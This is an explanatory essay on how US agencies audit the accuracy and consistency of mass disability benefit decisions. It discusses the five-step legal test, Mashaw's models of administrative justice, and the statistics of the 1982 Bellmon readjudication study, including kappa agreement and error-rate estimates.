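# Quality assurance and statistical auditing in mass benefit decisions

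## How disability claims are decided and what quality assurance adds

Mass benefit decisions are a government agency's rulings, made one claim at a time and in very large numbers, on who qualifies for payments such as disability benefits or veterans' compensation. Quality assurance is the agency's own review of those decisions to find and correct errors across a whole programme. Much of this review is statistical. The agency draws a sample of decisions, has other officials review them, and uses the results to estimate how often and where errors occur in the programme.

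The US Social Security Administration has some of the most extensive experience of quality assurance, as Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) note in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*. Its disability programmes show why agencies review a sample of decisions rather than all of them. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) it completed 2.36 million initial disability claims, according to its *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, part of its 2027 budget request. The state agencies that make these first decisions completed an average of 276 cases for each year of one person's work. At that rate, deciding the year's initial claims took roughly 8,500 years of one person's work, and deciding them all a second time would take about as many again.

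### The legal test and its five steps

The agency runs two disability programmes. Disability Insurance pays people who have worked and paid Social Security taxes for long enough. Supplemental Security Income pays people with little income and few assets, whether or not they have ever worked. Both programmes use the same definition of disability for adults, given in *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015), an article on the agency's use of data. The claimant must be unable to perform any "substantial gainful activity" because of a medically determinable impairment that will probably last at least twelve months or end in death.

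The statutory test for disability is strict. Since 1967 it has required that claimants be unable to do their previous work or, given their age, education and experience, any other substantial work that exists in the national economy. It makes no difference whether such a job exists nearby, is vacant, or would be offered to the claimant.

The agency's regulations turn the definition into five steps. *The Bellmon Report*, by the Social Security Administration, described them to Congress in 1982, and their basic order is the same today. Carl, an invented claimant, illustrates how they work. He is 52, has a high-school diploma and spent twenty years moving stock in a warehouse. He stopped working eight months ago with back pain and depression.

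The first step compares Carl's earnings with a monthly limit ($300 in 1982, far higher now). He earns nothing, so he passes, and this takes little judgment. At the second step, the decider asks whether he has a "severe" impairment, meaning one that significantly limits his ability to do basic work activities. The impairment must also meet the twelve-month requirement. Carl has been ill for eight months, so the decider has to predict whether the impairment will last another four.

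The third step lets the agency approve some claims early. The agency's published Medical Listings describe the signs, symptoms and laboratory findings of conditions serious enough to rule out work. Carl's scan shows worn discs but no pressure on a nerve, so he does not meet the listing for the spine. He could still qualify if his back problem and depression together are as severe as a listed condition. There is no formula for this comparison, so it rests on medical opinion.

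Before going further, the decider must determine Carl's residual functional capacity, the most he can still do despite his impairments. In a case like his, this step leaves the most room for disagreement, because pain does not show on a scan. One doctor reading the file might conclude that Carl can stand for six hours a day and lift twenty pounds, which makes him fit for "light" work. Another might believe more of what he reports and limit him to "sedentary" work, done mostly sitting down.

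At the fourth step the decider asks whether Carl can return to his old warehouse job. Either finding rules that out, though a third doctor who thought he could manage "medium" work might well end the claim here. At the fifth step the decider asks whether he can do other work, using agency tables that combine capacity with age, education and work experience. For a 52-year-old with Carl's schooling and no transferable skills, the table for sedentary work gives "disabled" and the table for light work gives "not disabled". If the decider chose light work, Carl's depression still matters, because the tables are only a guide when a claimant has mental as well as physical limits. Someone must then judge whether poor concentration rules out the remaining jobs.

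So two careful people can read Carl's file, make no slip of fact or law, and reach opposite results.

### From the state agency to the federal courts

Carl applies to the Social Security Administration (SSA), whose local office checks the non-medical conditions, such as his work record, and sends the file to his state's disability determination service. This state agency makes the first decision at federal expense. An examiner there requests records from Carl's doctors and can pay for an outside examination if the records don't contain enough evidence. Normally, a physician rates Carl's limits and the examiner, a layperson, decides whether he can still do any jobs. Since January 2025 the SSA has let experienced examiners approve some initial claims without a medical consultant, if the state has made every reasonable effort to recruit enough consultants. Ortis (2025), an SSA official, described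 the change in slides for the *National Organization of Social Security Claimants Representative Conference* and noted that it covers adults with physical impairments. Carl has depression, so a medical consultant would presumably still review his claim.

If the state agency turns him down, Carl has 60 days to ask for reconsideration, in which a different examiner and medical team review the claim afresh, along with any new evidence. If they also deny it, he has another 60 days to request a hearing, according to a guide for claimants from the AARP, an organisation for older Americans. An administrative law judge ("judge" from here on), an agency employee with statutory protections, holds the hearing. The judge is usually the first person with power over the claim to see Carl, and may question him and call expert witnesses.

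The Appeals Council, a body inside the Social Security Administration, reviews the judges' decisions. It takes up a case if the judge appears to have abused their discretion, made an error of law or reached findings without substantial evidence, or if the case raises a broad question of policy or procedure. New evidence can also justify review. The Council can decide the claim itself or remand it (send it back to be decided again). If it declines to review the case, the judge's decision stands and Carl can sue in a federal district court.

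The agency's budget request gives these figures for the first three levels in fiscal year 2025:

| Level | Cases completed | Cases pending | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claim | 2,361,000 | 885,000 | 226 days |
| Reconsideration | 605,000 | 370,000 | 241 days |
| Judge's hearing | 395,000 | 281,000 | 285 days |

The Appeals Council took an average of 229 days to process a request for review between October 2024 and March 2025, according to Ortis, and about 49,000 requests were pending in April 2025. The average times for the four stages add up to 981 days, or roughly two years and eight months, before a claimant reaches a court, excluding time spent preparing each appeal.

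Waits have shortened since. For October 2025 to April 2026, the Social Security Administration reported waits of 195 days for an initial claim and 266 for a hearing. The number of people waiting is less clear. The agency reported 853,000 initial claims pending in April, while *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news account of the agency's October announcement, gives a backlog of 911,000. The 911,000 figure is 23 per cent below that of fiscal year 2024 but slightly above the 885,000 in the table, if the counts cover the same claims.

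The grant rate, meaning the share of decided claims that the decider approves, varies widely by level. In the first half of the 2020s, state agencies approved somewhat more than a third of initial claims and around one in seven at reconsideration, while judges approved about half of their cases. Rates also change over time. Ray and Lubbers report that the share of hearing decisions favouring the claimant rose from 13 per cent in the late 1950s to 41.6 per cent by 1970. Such a rise could come from stronger claims, changes in the law or more generous deciders, and the rate alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

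### What appeals miss

The four levels of appeal check a decision only if the claimant appeals. In fiscal year 2025 there were 2.36 million initial decisions and 648,000 requests for reconsideration, so on the grant rates above, more than half of the people refused went no further. Some of them no doubt had weak claims. Others will have been too ill or too badly advised to continue, and a man with depression could plausibly miss a 60-day deadline. Ho and colleagues make the general point that rights which individuals must exercise themselves fail people who lack the means to do so.

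Appeals almost never correct mistaken approvals. A claimant who has won has no reason to challenge the approval, and the agency sends no one to argue against the claim at an ordinary hearing. The Appeals Council does receive a few appeals against favourable decisions, but Ray and Lubbers say the claimant in these cases usually accepts the result and disputes which impairment the judge relied on.

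Appeals are also slow to reveal anything. By the time a judge hears Carl his back may be worse and his file will probably contain records that the state agency never had. If the judge approves the claim, that does not establish that the first decision was wrong on the evidence of the day. (This is one of several reasons why appeal results make a biased measure of quality.)

An appeal also corrects only one case. Suppose Carl's examiner routinely treats a normal scan as proof that pain is mild. A judge who sees the mistake can correct Carl's claim, but the other claims the examiner handled the same way stay unchanged. Ho and colleagues argue that quality assurance is better placed to find the source of such errors and choose a remedy. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had already taken up this argument in 1973.

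In quality assurance, the agency chooses which cases to review. It can examine approvals as well as denials, compare examiners or offices, and address the causes of errors, for instance by rewriting an unclear instruction. The Social Security Administration's Office of Quality Review checks many state agency approvals, selects denials that a predictive model flags as error-prone, and runs a general quality review of state agency work. The Appeals Council can also review judges' decisions without a request from the claimant.

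Quality assurance does not replace the appeal. Carl cannot demand that his file be in the sample, and if it isn't, a review of other people's files will not get him his money. The review may improve the chances of later claimants with bad backs.

### The due process argument for accuracy across a system

American lawyers who want agencies to take this work seriously usually start from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. The agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after a paper review, and Eldridge argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled him to a hearing first. The Court disagreed. To decide how much procedure due process requires, it weighed three things: the individual's interest in the benefit; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the likely value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest,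 including the cost of those safeguards.

The second factor, the risk of error, is a frequency, so it cannot be judged from a single file. The Court said it was concerned with the general run of cases, not rare exceptions. The parties disagreed about the size of the risk. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent counting only the reconsidered decisions that claimants had appealed, and 3.3 per cent counting all decisions.

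Ho and colleagues, like several earlier scholars, conclude that the *Mathews* test is best understood as requiring accuracy in the system as a whole. If so, an agency that does not know its error rate cannot tell whether its procedures are good enough, and quality assurance becomes part of what it owes claimants, even when none has complained. This goes further than the Court did, since the judgment settled when a hearing must take place and did not order any agency to audit itself. But the reasoning seems sound to the extent that the test depends on an error rate, because an agency needs some way to estimate that rate.

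### Two kinds of error, and the difference between accuracy and consistency

A wrongful denial deprives someone who cannot work of the income the law provides. A wrongful grant spends public money on someone who does not qualify, often for years, and weakens confidence in the programme. These errors can offset each other in the totals. If 400 of 1,000 claims qualify, and the agency approves 340 of those and 40 that do not qualify, its grant rate is 38 per cent, close to the correct 40 per cent. Yet it has decided 100 claims wrongly, 60 by denying them and 40 by granting them. An agency that watches only its grant rate will see almost no sign of these errors, and one that reviews only its approvals will miss the 60 wrongful denials.

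Each agency's definition of quality determines what counts as an error. The Social Security Administration asks that a decision be "factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record, and policy compliant" (quoted by Ho and colleagues). The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' benefit cases, looks for decisions free of deficiencies. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' disputes, includes style and citation format in its definition. A reported accuracy rate is the share of reviewed decisions in which reviewers found no error of the kind they count, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know which errors those are.

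Consistency, which is separate from accuracy, means that similar cases get the same result whoever decides them. If a state agency's examiners all undervalue pain in the same way, their decisions are consistent but often wrong. Inconsistency, however, can be used to calculate a minimum error rate. Suppose two examiners decide the same 100 files separately and disagree on 20. If every file has one right answer, at least one examiner must be wrong on each of those 20, so their average error rate is at least 10 per cent. A reviewer can work that out without knowing the right answer to any of the files. The true rate may be higher, because the examiners may have made the same mistake in some of the 80 files where they agree.

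The calculation assumes that there is one right answer, but Carl's case may not have one. If the evidence reasonably supports both light and sedentary work, either decision could pass a review of whether the record supports it, even though one examiner would award Carl benefits and the other would deny them.

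## Three ideas of what makes a decision just

If Carl's file supports both light and sedentary work, a reviewer can't assess the examiner's decision just by comparing it with the right answer. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, offered other standards in *Bureaucratic Justice*, a 1983 book on Social Security disability claims. He defined the justice of an administrative system as the qualities of its decision process that give people reasons to accept its decisions. Critics of the disability programme disagreed about what those qualities were. Mashaw traced their complaints to three models of a just decision, which he called bureaucratic rationality, professional treatment and moral judgment. *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*, by Halliday and Scott, describes the models in detail.

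### Carl's claim under each model

The goal of bureaucratic rationality is to carry out a policy accurately and at low cost. Congress has already made the value judgments about who should receive benefits, so the decider only has to establish the facts and apply the rules. The typical decider is a claims examiner who works from detailed instructions and has little discretion. The decisions are legitimate because they carry out choices that an elected legislature made, and because an economical process leaves money for other public purposes. This approach typically fails when a decision follows every instruction but misses something important about the person.

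Carl's examiner would collect his records, get a medical consultant's rating and look up the result in the agency's table. Suppose the consultant follows the guidance on weighing reported pain against a scan and finds him fit for light work. Unless his poor concentration rules out the remaining jobs, he is denied benefits even though he badly needs the money.

Professional treatment aims to meet the client's needs. Typically, a doctor or other professional decides by combining the records with their own observations. Mashaw called these conclusions "as much art as science", and the professional revises them if a treatment fails or the client's condition changes. Legitimacy comes from applying the right expertise to one person's situation, within a relationship of service. The danger is that nobody can check the professional's discretion. Two competent doctors may treat similar people differently,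 and an outsider will struggle to tell good judgment from habit or favouritism.

A doctor deciding Carl's claim this way would see him several times. She might treat his depression, send him to physiotherapy, recommend a year's income while he trains for desk work, and then reassess him. Carl would get support for now, but the disability programme has little room for such a plan because its deciders must approve or deny a claim.

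Moral judgment comes from the courts. The decider, typically a judge, aims to settle a claim of right, including questions of value such as what is reasonable and what a person deserves. A benefits hearing usually has no opposing party, but the agency still treats the claimant as someone asserting a right. The decision is legitimate if the claimant had what Mashaw called a "full and equal opportunity to obtain one's entitlements". This approach fails when a claimant is too ill or badly informed to use that opportunity, or when judges have different ideas of what people deserve.

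At a hearing, Carl could explain how long he can stand and how his back affects his day. A judge who believed him would find that he can do only sedentary work and approve the claim. A more sceptical judge might deny it, and under this model the denial would also be just, provided Carl had a proper chance to answer the judge's doubts.

### What an auditor would check

*Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems* (Arvind, Halliday and Stirton, 2024) reduces each model to the basic question a decision-maker has to answer. The table applies these questions to Carl and adds the checks an auditor would make under each model.

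| Model | The decider's question | What the auditor checks | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic rationality | What is the truth about Carl's circumstances? | Conformity with policy: complete evidence and correct use of the rules | The examiner overlooked a hospital report |
| Professional treatment | What does Carl need? | Clinical soundness, and whether Carl benefited | The doctor missed a treatable illness |
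| Moral judgment | What does Carl deserve? | The fairness of the hearing | The judge relied on a doubt that Carl had no chance to answer |

These audits need different evidence. A reviewer can check conformity with policy from the file, without meeting Carl, so this audit suits large random samples. A clinical audit may need a second examination, and finding out whether Carl benefited means contacting him months later. Auditing a hearing means listening to the recording.

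Part of fairness can be audited with a checklist. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a father jailed by a family court over unpaid child support had no automatic right to a lawyer, but it still found his hearing inadequate. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) sets out the four safeguards the Court named: notice that ability to pay was a critical issue, a form to collect financial information, a chance to respond to questions about that information, and an express finding on ability to pay. An auditor could check for similar safeguards in Carl's case without deciding whether he is disabled: whether he knew that his ability to stand was critical, whether the hearing office asked him for details about it, whether he could respond to doubts, and whether the judge made a clear finding.

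The Social Security Administration's definition of quality reflects mostly bureaucratic rationality, with some concern for procedure. It doesn't include whether the decision helped the claimant. The agency could fairly reply that Congress asked it to identify people who cannot work, which is a different task from treating them.

### Why the models compete

Mashaw found all three models attractive but did not think an agency could fully satisfy them together. In practice, he wrote, the logic of each "tends to drive the characteristics of the others from the field". Carl's claim can pass through all three, since an examiner applies the rules, a medical consultant uses clinical judgment and a judge holds a hearing. Tighter instructions on pain may help examiners agree more often, but they leave the consultant less room for judgment. If the agency gives judges more freedom to weigh testimony,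 claimants may get a fuller hearing, but similar claims are more likely to end differently.

*Bureaucratic Justice* reported that the share of state agency disability awards based on the Medical Listings, the more objective part of the test, doubled between 1975 and 1980, according to *Need Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (1983), a review essay on the book. The rise is some evidence for Mashaw's account of rules displacing judgment, though a change in the kinds of illness claimants had could also have contributed to it.

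### The case for managed bureaucracy

Since the models conflict, an agency needs to decide which should dominate. Mashaw chose bureaucratic rationality. He argued that few claimants can make good use of hearings and appeals, so the agency should take responsibility for accuracy itself. Its managers should set standards, audit decisions continually to measure their quality, and respond to recurring errors with training, money or extra staff. He had developed this argument in a 1973 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States and a 1974 article.

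This argument depends on a distinction between courts and agencies. For Mashaw, a court exists mainly to settle disputes, so it has still done its job when a debtor loses after forgetting to raise a good defence. A benefits agency exists to carry out a policy, so it has made an error if Carl is disabled but loses because he described his pain badly.

By 1983 Mashaw considered bureaucratic rationality, as the Social Security Administration practised it, "a promising form of administrative justice". He thought it could pursue collective goals without sacrificing too much individual freedom or democratic control. He called attempts to reform the agency through court-style hearings and judicial review "wrongheaded". He argued that administrative lawyers concentrated on appeals, while the agency decided most claims without their influence.

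His practical proposals, however, also borrowed from moral judgment and professional treatment. They included interviewing claimants at reconsideration, paying for their representation, and using panels of professionals from several fields, so he evidently thought an agency could combine the models to some extent. He also accepted that the agency might be managing appearances in its own organisational interest. This matters for quality assurance because the agency both makes the decisions and reports on how good they are.

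### The reviewers' replies

Reviewers of the book disagreed sharply. Boyer (1984), in *From Discretionary to Bureaucratic Justice*, was favourable, and The Portobello Bookshop quotes Boyer calling it "exceptionally valuable". Greenberg (1984), in *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*, called it "a paean to the unleashed bureaucracy". Greenberg was the judge in charge of the Social Security Administration's hearing office in Springfield, Massachusetts, so he had a personal stake in how much power managers have over judges.

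Greenberg agreed that the system was badly inconsistent, with some judges reversing 10 per cent of the denials before them and others 90 per cent. But he wanted law to correct this, with less discretion for managers. The official who denied a claim would defend the decision at a hearing, and the Appeals Council would publish rulings that judges had to follow. This could plausibly make decisions more consistent, and it would leave the reasons for each ruling open to public criticism. But it requires a manageable number of appeals, and Greenberg acknowledged that the caseload, with more than 800 judges facing 320,000 hearing requests, prevented it from working. He hoped that clearer standards would discourage appeals, but offered no test of that prediction.

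Greenberg's objection to the disability test itself is harder for Mashaw to answer. Bureaucratic rationality takes its legitimacy from the value judgments Congress has made. Greenberg argued that, short of coma and death, no clinical finding always means that a person cannot work. If he was right, Congress left part of the judgment unmade, and whoever chooses between light and sedentary work for Carl has to make it. Stricter instructions could make examiners choose the same way without showing that Congress had intended that choice.

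The answer to *Need Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* depends on the model. Under bureaucratic rationality, two people with identical files should get the same result. But a doctor might reasonably treat them differently, because people with the same scan can have different needs. Two judges could also give both people a fair hearing and reach different conclusions. An auditor who counts every such difference as an error is therefore using bureaucratic rationality, the model Mashaw prefers.

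Even someone who wants consistency need not rely on instructions from managers. The essay suggests regular discussions in which judges compare how they decide cases, and notes that Mashaw's earlier research considered panels of several judges. Panels would probably even out individual differences, but would use more judge time per case.

### Later additions to the models

Michael Adler, a British scholar of administrative justice, thought the three models no longer covered how governments ran public services. In 2003 he added three more. In the managerial model, managers are free to run their departments but must meet published performance standards. The consumerist model aims to satisfy users, who can complain or seek compensation. In the market model, people choose between competing providers and can leave one they dislike.

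Critics questioned whether these models describe how to decide a claim. The administrative law scholar Paul Daly argued in *Thinking about Administrative Justice*, on the blog Administrative Law Matters, that the managerial and consumerist models mostly concern internal management and complaints. A doctor who has to meet a waiting-time target, for example, may still diagnose patients in the same way. Arvind and colleagues defend Adler by arguing that he was describing whole systems, including the ways people can challenge a decision.

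Mashaw's models help an auditor decide what to look for in Carl's file, and Adler's managerial model describes what can happen to the audit results afterwards. An agency committed to bureaucratic rationality uses an accuracy rate to find and correct mistakes, while a manager who is judged by the rate also has a reason to make it look good.

Halliday and Scott instead argue that there was no reason to expect Mashaw's models to be a complete set, because he drew them from complaints about one American programme at one time. They use a classification by Robert Kagan, another scholar of bureaucracy, to show that the models leave out informal negotiation between the agency and the claimant. In such a negotiation, Carl might agree to a trial period of part-time work with continued support.

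Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien objected in a 2019 book that the models of Mashaw and Adler focus too narrowly on individual cases. Daly replied in *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* that Mashaw was interpreting the systems of his own time, and that his models don't prevent officials from investigating wider problems. But Daly accepted that the models don't address how an agency should correct its system. Mashaw's earlier work on management is a better guide to that question.

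### The managerial idea in the courts

Mashaw himself thought that more than accuracy mattered. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), he criticised the *Mathews* decision for concentrating on technique and neglecting the values that due process should protect. His 1985 book *Due Process in the Administrative State* went further and treated accuracy as a partial substitute for a deeper concern with individual dignity. Cass (1986), in a review of the book, admired much of it but found its attempt to build a new general theory the least successful part.

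*The New Due Process* tries to combine accuracy and dignity in the American civil courts, a setting Mashaw had largely left out. In debt cases, a company with a lawyer typically sues a person without one, and studies in several places found that roughly nine in ten defendants never respond. Marcus and colleagues propose keeping the hearing but having judges ask the questions an unrepresented person would not know to raise, and having court managers look for and correct recurring errors. They reject management alone because it cannot give people the experience of being heard. A standard form, for instance, may collect the relevant facts more reliably but leave people less freedom to tell their own story.

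Their main example of court management comes from Los Angeles, where the county court receives about 30,000 requests a year for default judgments, which a creditor can win when the debtor doesn't respond. Since 2015, staff lawyers have checked the creditor's documents in some types of debt case before the court enters judgment, with only a few minutes for each request. A later, more careful review found that more than 10 per cent of the judgments had legal defects that should have blocked them or substantially reduced the amount. Another 30 per cent had problems serious enough to require the creditor to amend or refile the request. By summer 2026 the court was introducing an AI tool to do the same check.

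These findings support Mashaw's view that a right to be heard does little for people who never appear. They also show that a routine check can miss many errors. Marcus and colleagues say that error rates must be higher in courts without such a check. That seems likely, but the Los Angeles review had no comparison group, so it does not show how many errors the staff lawyers prevented.

Mashaw's distinction between courts and agencies poses a problem for the proposal. If a court's job is only to settle disputes, a debtor's failure to raise a defence does not make the judgment wrong. Marcus and colleagues answer that legislatures have changed the job. Several states now forbid a judge to enter a default judgment unless the creditor has filed proof of the debt, so a judgment without that proof is an error even if the debtor never objects. This answer is convincing where such a law exists, but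 weaker where judges have broad discretion. Such laws also make auditing easier, because a reviewer can check the file against a list of required documents, which a disability reviewer cannot do when deciding how long Carl can stand.

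## Measuring accuracy when the right answer is unknown

To calculate an accuracy rate, reviewers need a correct answer to compare each decision with, and no test provides one for disability decisions. Under the statute, the question is whether Carl could do any substantial work that exists in the national economy, and nobody can observe the answer directly. He may never try the jobs in question, and if he tries and fails, the employer or the job market may be the reason.

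In *The Welfare State and Mass Justice*, Dixon (1972) compared this standard with those for pensions. Age and years of work are matters of record, and even the capacity to do one's last job is a fairly concrete question. Capacity for any job is much vaguer, and Dixon warned that it could lead to different decisions on similar facts. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, likewise conclude in *The Dynamics of Disability* that the decision unavoidably involves some judgment about capacity for work.

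Medical tests can't measure Carl's pain, so they settle only part of the question. The National Academies' *Conflicts and Contradictions in the Disability Program* finds tension between legal, medical and judicial views of claimants like him, who have chronic pain that clinical evidence does not fully explain.

Researchers and agencies have therefore used substitutes for the right answer, each of which depends on an assumption.

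### Expert panels and later events

In the 1960s the sociologist Saad Nagi arranged for teams of doctors, psychologists, vocational counsellors and other professionals to make their own assessments of applicants. His book *Disability and Rehabilitation* (1969) compared their conclusions with the agency's decisions. The teams judged that about a fifth of the people the agency had approved could work, and that nearly half of those it had refused could not.

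These figures are error rates only if the teams were applying the legal test. Clinicians who are used to helping patients may count someone as disabled because employers are unlikely to hire that person, a factor the statute requires decision-makers to ignore. A panel also costs far more than a file review, so an agency could use one only on a small sample of cases.

A cheaper method is to track what happens to people after a refusal. The economist John Bound reported in 1989 that fewer than half of the rejected male applicants he studied were working. This suggests that many were unable to work, but some may have found no job, and others may have stayed out of work to protect an appeal. A person who does return to work may have recovered since the decision, or may be working through severe pain because they need the money. Earnings are even less useful for checking approvals, because the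 benefit itself discourages work.

Death soon after a refusal is harder to dismiss as evidence that the refusal was wrong, though it can result from an accident or a new illness. This measure also misses most of the difficult cases, which involve conditions that are rarely fatal, such as back pain.

### The 1982 readjudication study

In readjudication, a second decider decides the same case file without knowing the first result. The agency can then compare two decisions made on the same evidence. To call the second decision correct, however, the agency must assume that the second decider uses the right standard and makes fewer mistakes than the first.

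The Social Security Administration tried this on a large scale for the *Bellmon Report* of 1982. Congress was concerned about how many claims judges were granting after state agencies had refused them. The Administration drew a stratified sample, dividing judges' decisions between September 1980 and January 1981 into twelve groups and sampling at random from each. It grouped the decisions by type of benefit, by result, and by whether the judge's usual grant rate was low (up to 55 per cent), medium (56 to 70) or high (71 or more).

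Because of workload pressures, the agency cut the planned sample from 4,800 cases to 3,600, taking the whole reduction from the denials. Each reviewed case represented between three and sixty decisions, depending on its group. The agency weighted the results accordingly, so the percentages describe judges' decisions in general.

Staff sealed each judge's decision in an envelope before anyone reviewed the file. Examiners and doctors from the agency's Office of Assessment then decided all the cases under the instructions that bind state agencies. The Appeals Council also decided cases, using the standards that bind judges. It did not have enough staff to review every case, so it received all those in which the Office disagreed with the judge and a sixth of those in which they agreed. It decided 2,183 cases, and the agency gave those in which the Office and the judge agreed six times the weight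 to make up for the ones the Council did not receive. None of the reviewers met the claimants, and the reviewers' decisions had no effect on anyone's benefits.

The judges had granted 64 per cent of the cases. The Appeals Council would have granted 48 per cent, and the Office of Assessment 13 per cent.

The Office applied different rules from the judges, so the 13 per cent does not show what share of the judges' cases deserved benefits. Judges could find a claimant unfit even for sedentary work, or disabled by severe pain combined with another impairment. State agency instructions did not recognise either as a separate ground for approval. These two grounds, together with combinations of mental and physical disorders, accounted for grants in 28 per cent of the judges' cases and 16 per cent of the Council's, but only 0.4 per cent of the Office's.

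The judges and the Office differed in their habits as well as their rules. The Office would have refused 39 per cent of the cases because the impairment was not "severe", a ground that judges used in 11 per cent, even though their written definitions were fairly close. Many judges also gave considerable weight to a treating doctor's opinion that the patient could not work, while the Office relied on government doctors who had read the file.

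### Agreement between the judges and the Appeals Council

The judges and the Council were supposed to be applying the same standards, so their disagreements reveal more about consistency. The published figures give this breakdown, as percentages of all cases:

| | Council would grant | Council would deny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge granted | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Judge denied | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

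The judges and the Council agreed on about 69 per cent of cases (the rounded figures in the table add up to 68). Some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read the files. If the judges had granted 64 per cent of cases at random and the Council 48 per cent, both would have granted 31 per cent (0.64 × 0.48) and both would have denied 19 per cent (0.36 × 0.52). They would therefore have agreed on about 49 per cent of cases by chance.

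Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far actual agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

kappa = (0.688 − 0.494) ÷ (1 − 0.494) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa for the judges and the Council was a little over a third, which is poor for two bodies applying the same law to the same files.

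Kappa counts a mistake that both deciders make as agreement, and when they disagree it does not show who was right. If every case has one right answer, the 31 per cent disagreement means that their average error rate was at least about 16 per cent, but kappa does not show how many of the errors each decider made.

It also combines two problems, a difference in strictness and disagreement about which claims are strong. The Council was stricter overall, but it would still have granted 21 per cent of the cases that judges denied, so the two bodies must often have disagreed about which claims were the strong ones. If the Council had differed only in being stricter, it would have refused some of the judges' grants and left every denial alone, and agreement would have been 84 per cent and kappa about 0.68.

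The Office of Assessment shows the opposite pattern. Its kappa with the judges is only about 0.11, but it would have granted 4 per cent of the cases they denied. Nearly all of their disagreement came from the Office's much stricter standard. The Office and the judges mainly needed a common rule, but someone who saw only the two kappas might give both pairs of deciders the same training.

### Taking the Appeals Council as correct

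The agency treated the Council's decision as the correct one under the judges' standards, since the Council had the final say within the agency. That is a reason to follow its decisions, but it doesn't establish that the Council made fewer mistakes. If one accepts the assumption anyway, the results for the three groups of judges can be turned into error rates. All the figures here are percentages of the group's cases:

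| Judges' usual grant rate | Judges granted | Grants the Council would refuse | Denials the Council would grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 15 | 12 |
| Medium | 65 | 21 | 7 |
| High | 81 | 39 | 3 |

The Council itself would have granted 47, 51 and 46 per cent of the three groups' cases. These similar rates suggest that the groups heard similar claims, and that most of the difference came from the judges.

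On this measure, high-granting judges made errors in about 42 per cent of their cases, compared with 27 or 28 per cent for the low and medium groups. Standard errors for groups of this size are up to about five percentage points, so the difference between the low and medium groups is within sampling error, but the high group's higher rate is probably real.

The agency concluded that its new programme for reviewing judges' decisions should concentrate on judges with high grant rates. Reviewing these judges would find many errors per case. But low-granting judges wrongly denied 12 per cent of their cases, four times the share for high-granting judges, and a review of grants would find none of those wrongful denials. Low-granting judges' overall error rate looks moderate because they make fewer wrongful grants.

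The results also depend on using the Council as the standard. If the Council was too strict, some of the grants it would have refused were correct, and some of the denials it accepted were wrong. High-granting judges would then have been more accurate than measured, and low-granting judges less accurate.

### Removing the hearing and the later evidence

To test how much the hearing and newer medical records mattered, the agency had other judges decide about 1,000 of the cases again, with less information.

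For the first test, staff typed up the hearing recordings and deleted the claimant's testimony and any remarks about the claimant's appearance, but kept what expert witnesses had said. A sample of 48 judges, chosen so that their grant rates had a similar spread to those of judges generally, then decided the cases. The original judges had granted 63 per cent of the cases, and the new ones 46 per cent.

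Seeing and hearing the claimant may well explain much of this fall. A judge can watch Carl struggle to get out of a chair, and may also feel sympathy for him. But the new judges knew that nobody's benefits depended on their decisions, which could have made them stricter or more generous. The agency acknowledged this possible "study effect", but the study had no control group of judges re-deciding the complete files under the same conditions to measure it. The Appeals Council reached a rate of 48 per cent without removing any testimony, which suggests that a second decision on paper can produce a rate this low anyway.

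For the second test, staff also removed all the evidence added after the state agency's reconsideration. Another 48 judges granted 31 per cent of the cases. This comparison is stronger because both sets of judges knew they were in a study, so the effect of taking part should largely cancel out.

The study also had a built-in check, because about a fifth of the files contained no later evidence and both sets of judges therefore read the same material. Their grant rates for those files were 36 and 40 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Where the later evidence was purely medical, removing it cut the grant rate from 49 to 29 per cent. Additional evidence about jobs and skills made no significant difference.

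Almost all the new medical evidence concerned a condition the claimant had already reported. The study could not distinguish evidence that the condition had got worse from fuller documentation of how bad it already was. The state agency's refusal could have been right at the time if the condition had since got worse, but if the new records only documented it more fully, the agency had refused someone who already qualified.

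Even with the hearing and the later evidence removed, judges granted 31 per cent of these cases, while the Office of Assessment would have granted 12 per cent. The remaining gap of 19 percentage points can be attributed to differences in standards and habits, but its size depends on whether standards are compared before or after the later evidence is removed. With that evidence left in, the judges granted 46 per cent and the Office 15 per cent, a gap of 31 points. New medical records changed many of the judges' decisions but few of the Office's, so there is no single correct way to divide the difference between evidence and standards.

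### Models that treat disability as unobserved

Some economists treat a person's true disability as unknown and estimate it from several imperfect signals, rather than assuming that one decider is correct. The table of judges' and Council decisions shows why this method needs extra assumptions. Its four cells add up to 100 per cent, so it gives only three independent numbers, but a simple model has five unknowns: the share of claimants who are truly disabled, and each decider's rates of wrongful grants and wrongful denials.

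Many different answers therefore fit the table perfectly, and the data cannot show which is correct. If the Council is always right, 48 per cent of claimants qualify and the judges wrongly granted 24 per cent of all cases. If the judges are always right, 64 per cent qualify and the Council would have wrongly denied the same 24 per cent.

A third decider would provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is usually enough to solve the model. This works only if the deciders err independently. If all three distrust reports of pain when a scan looks normal, the model will tend to count their shared mistake as correct.

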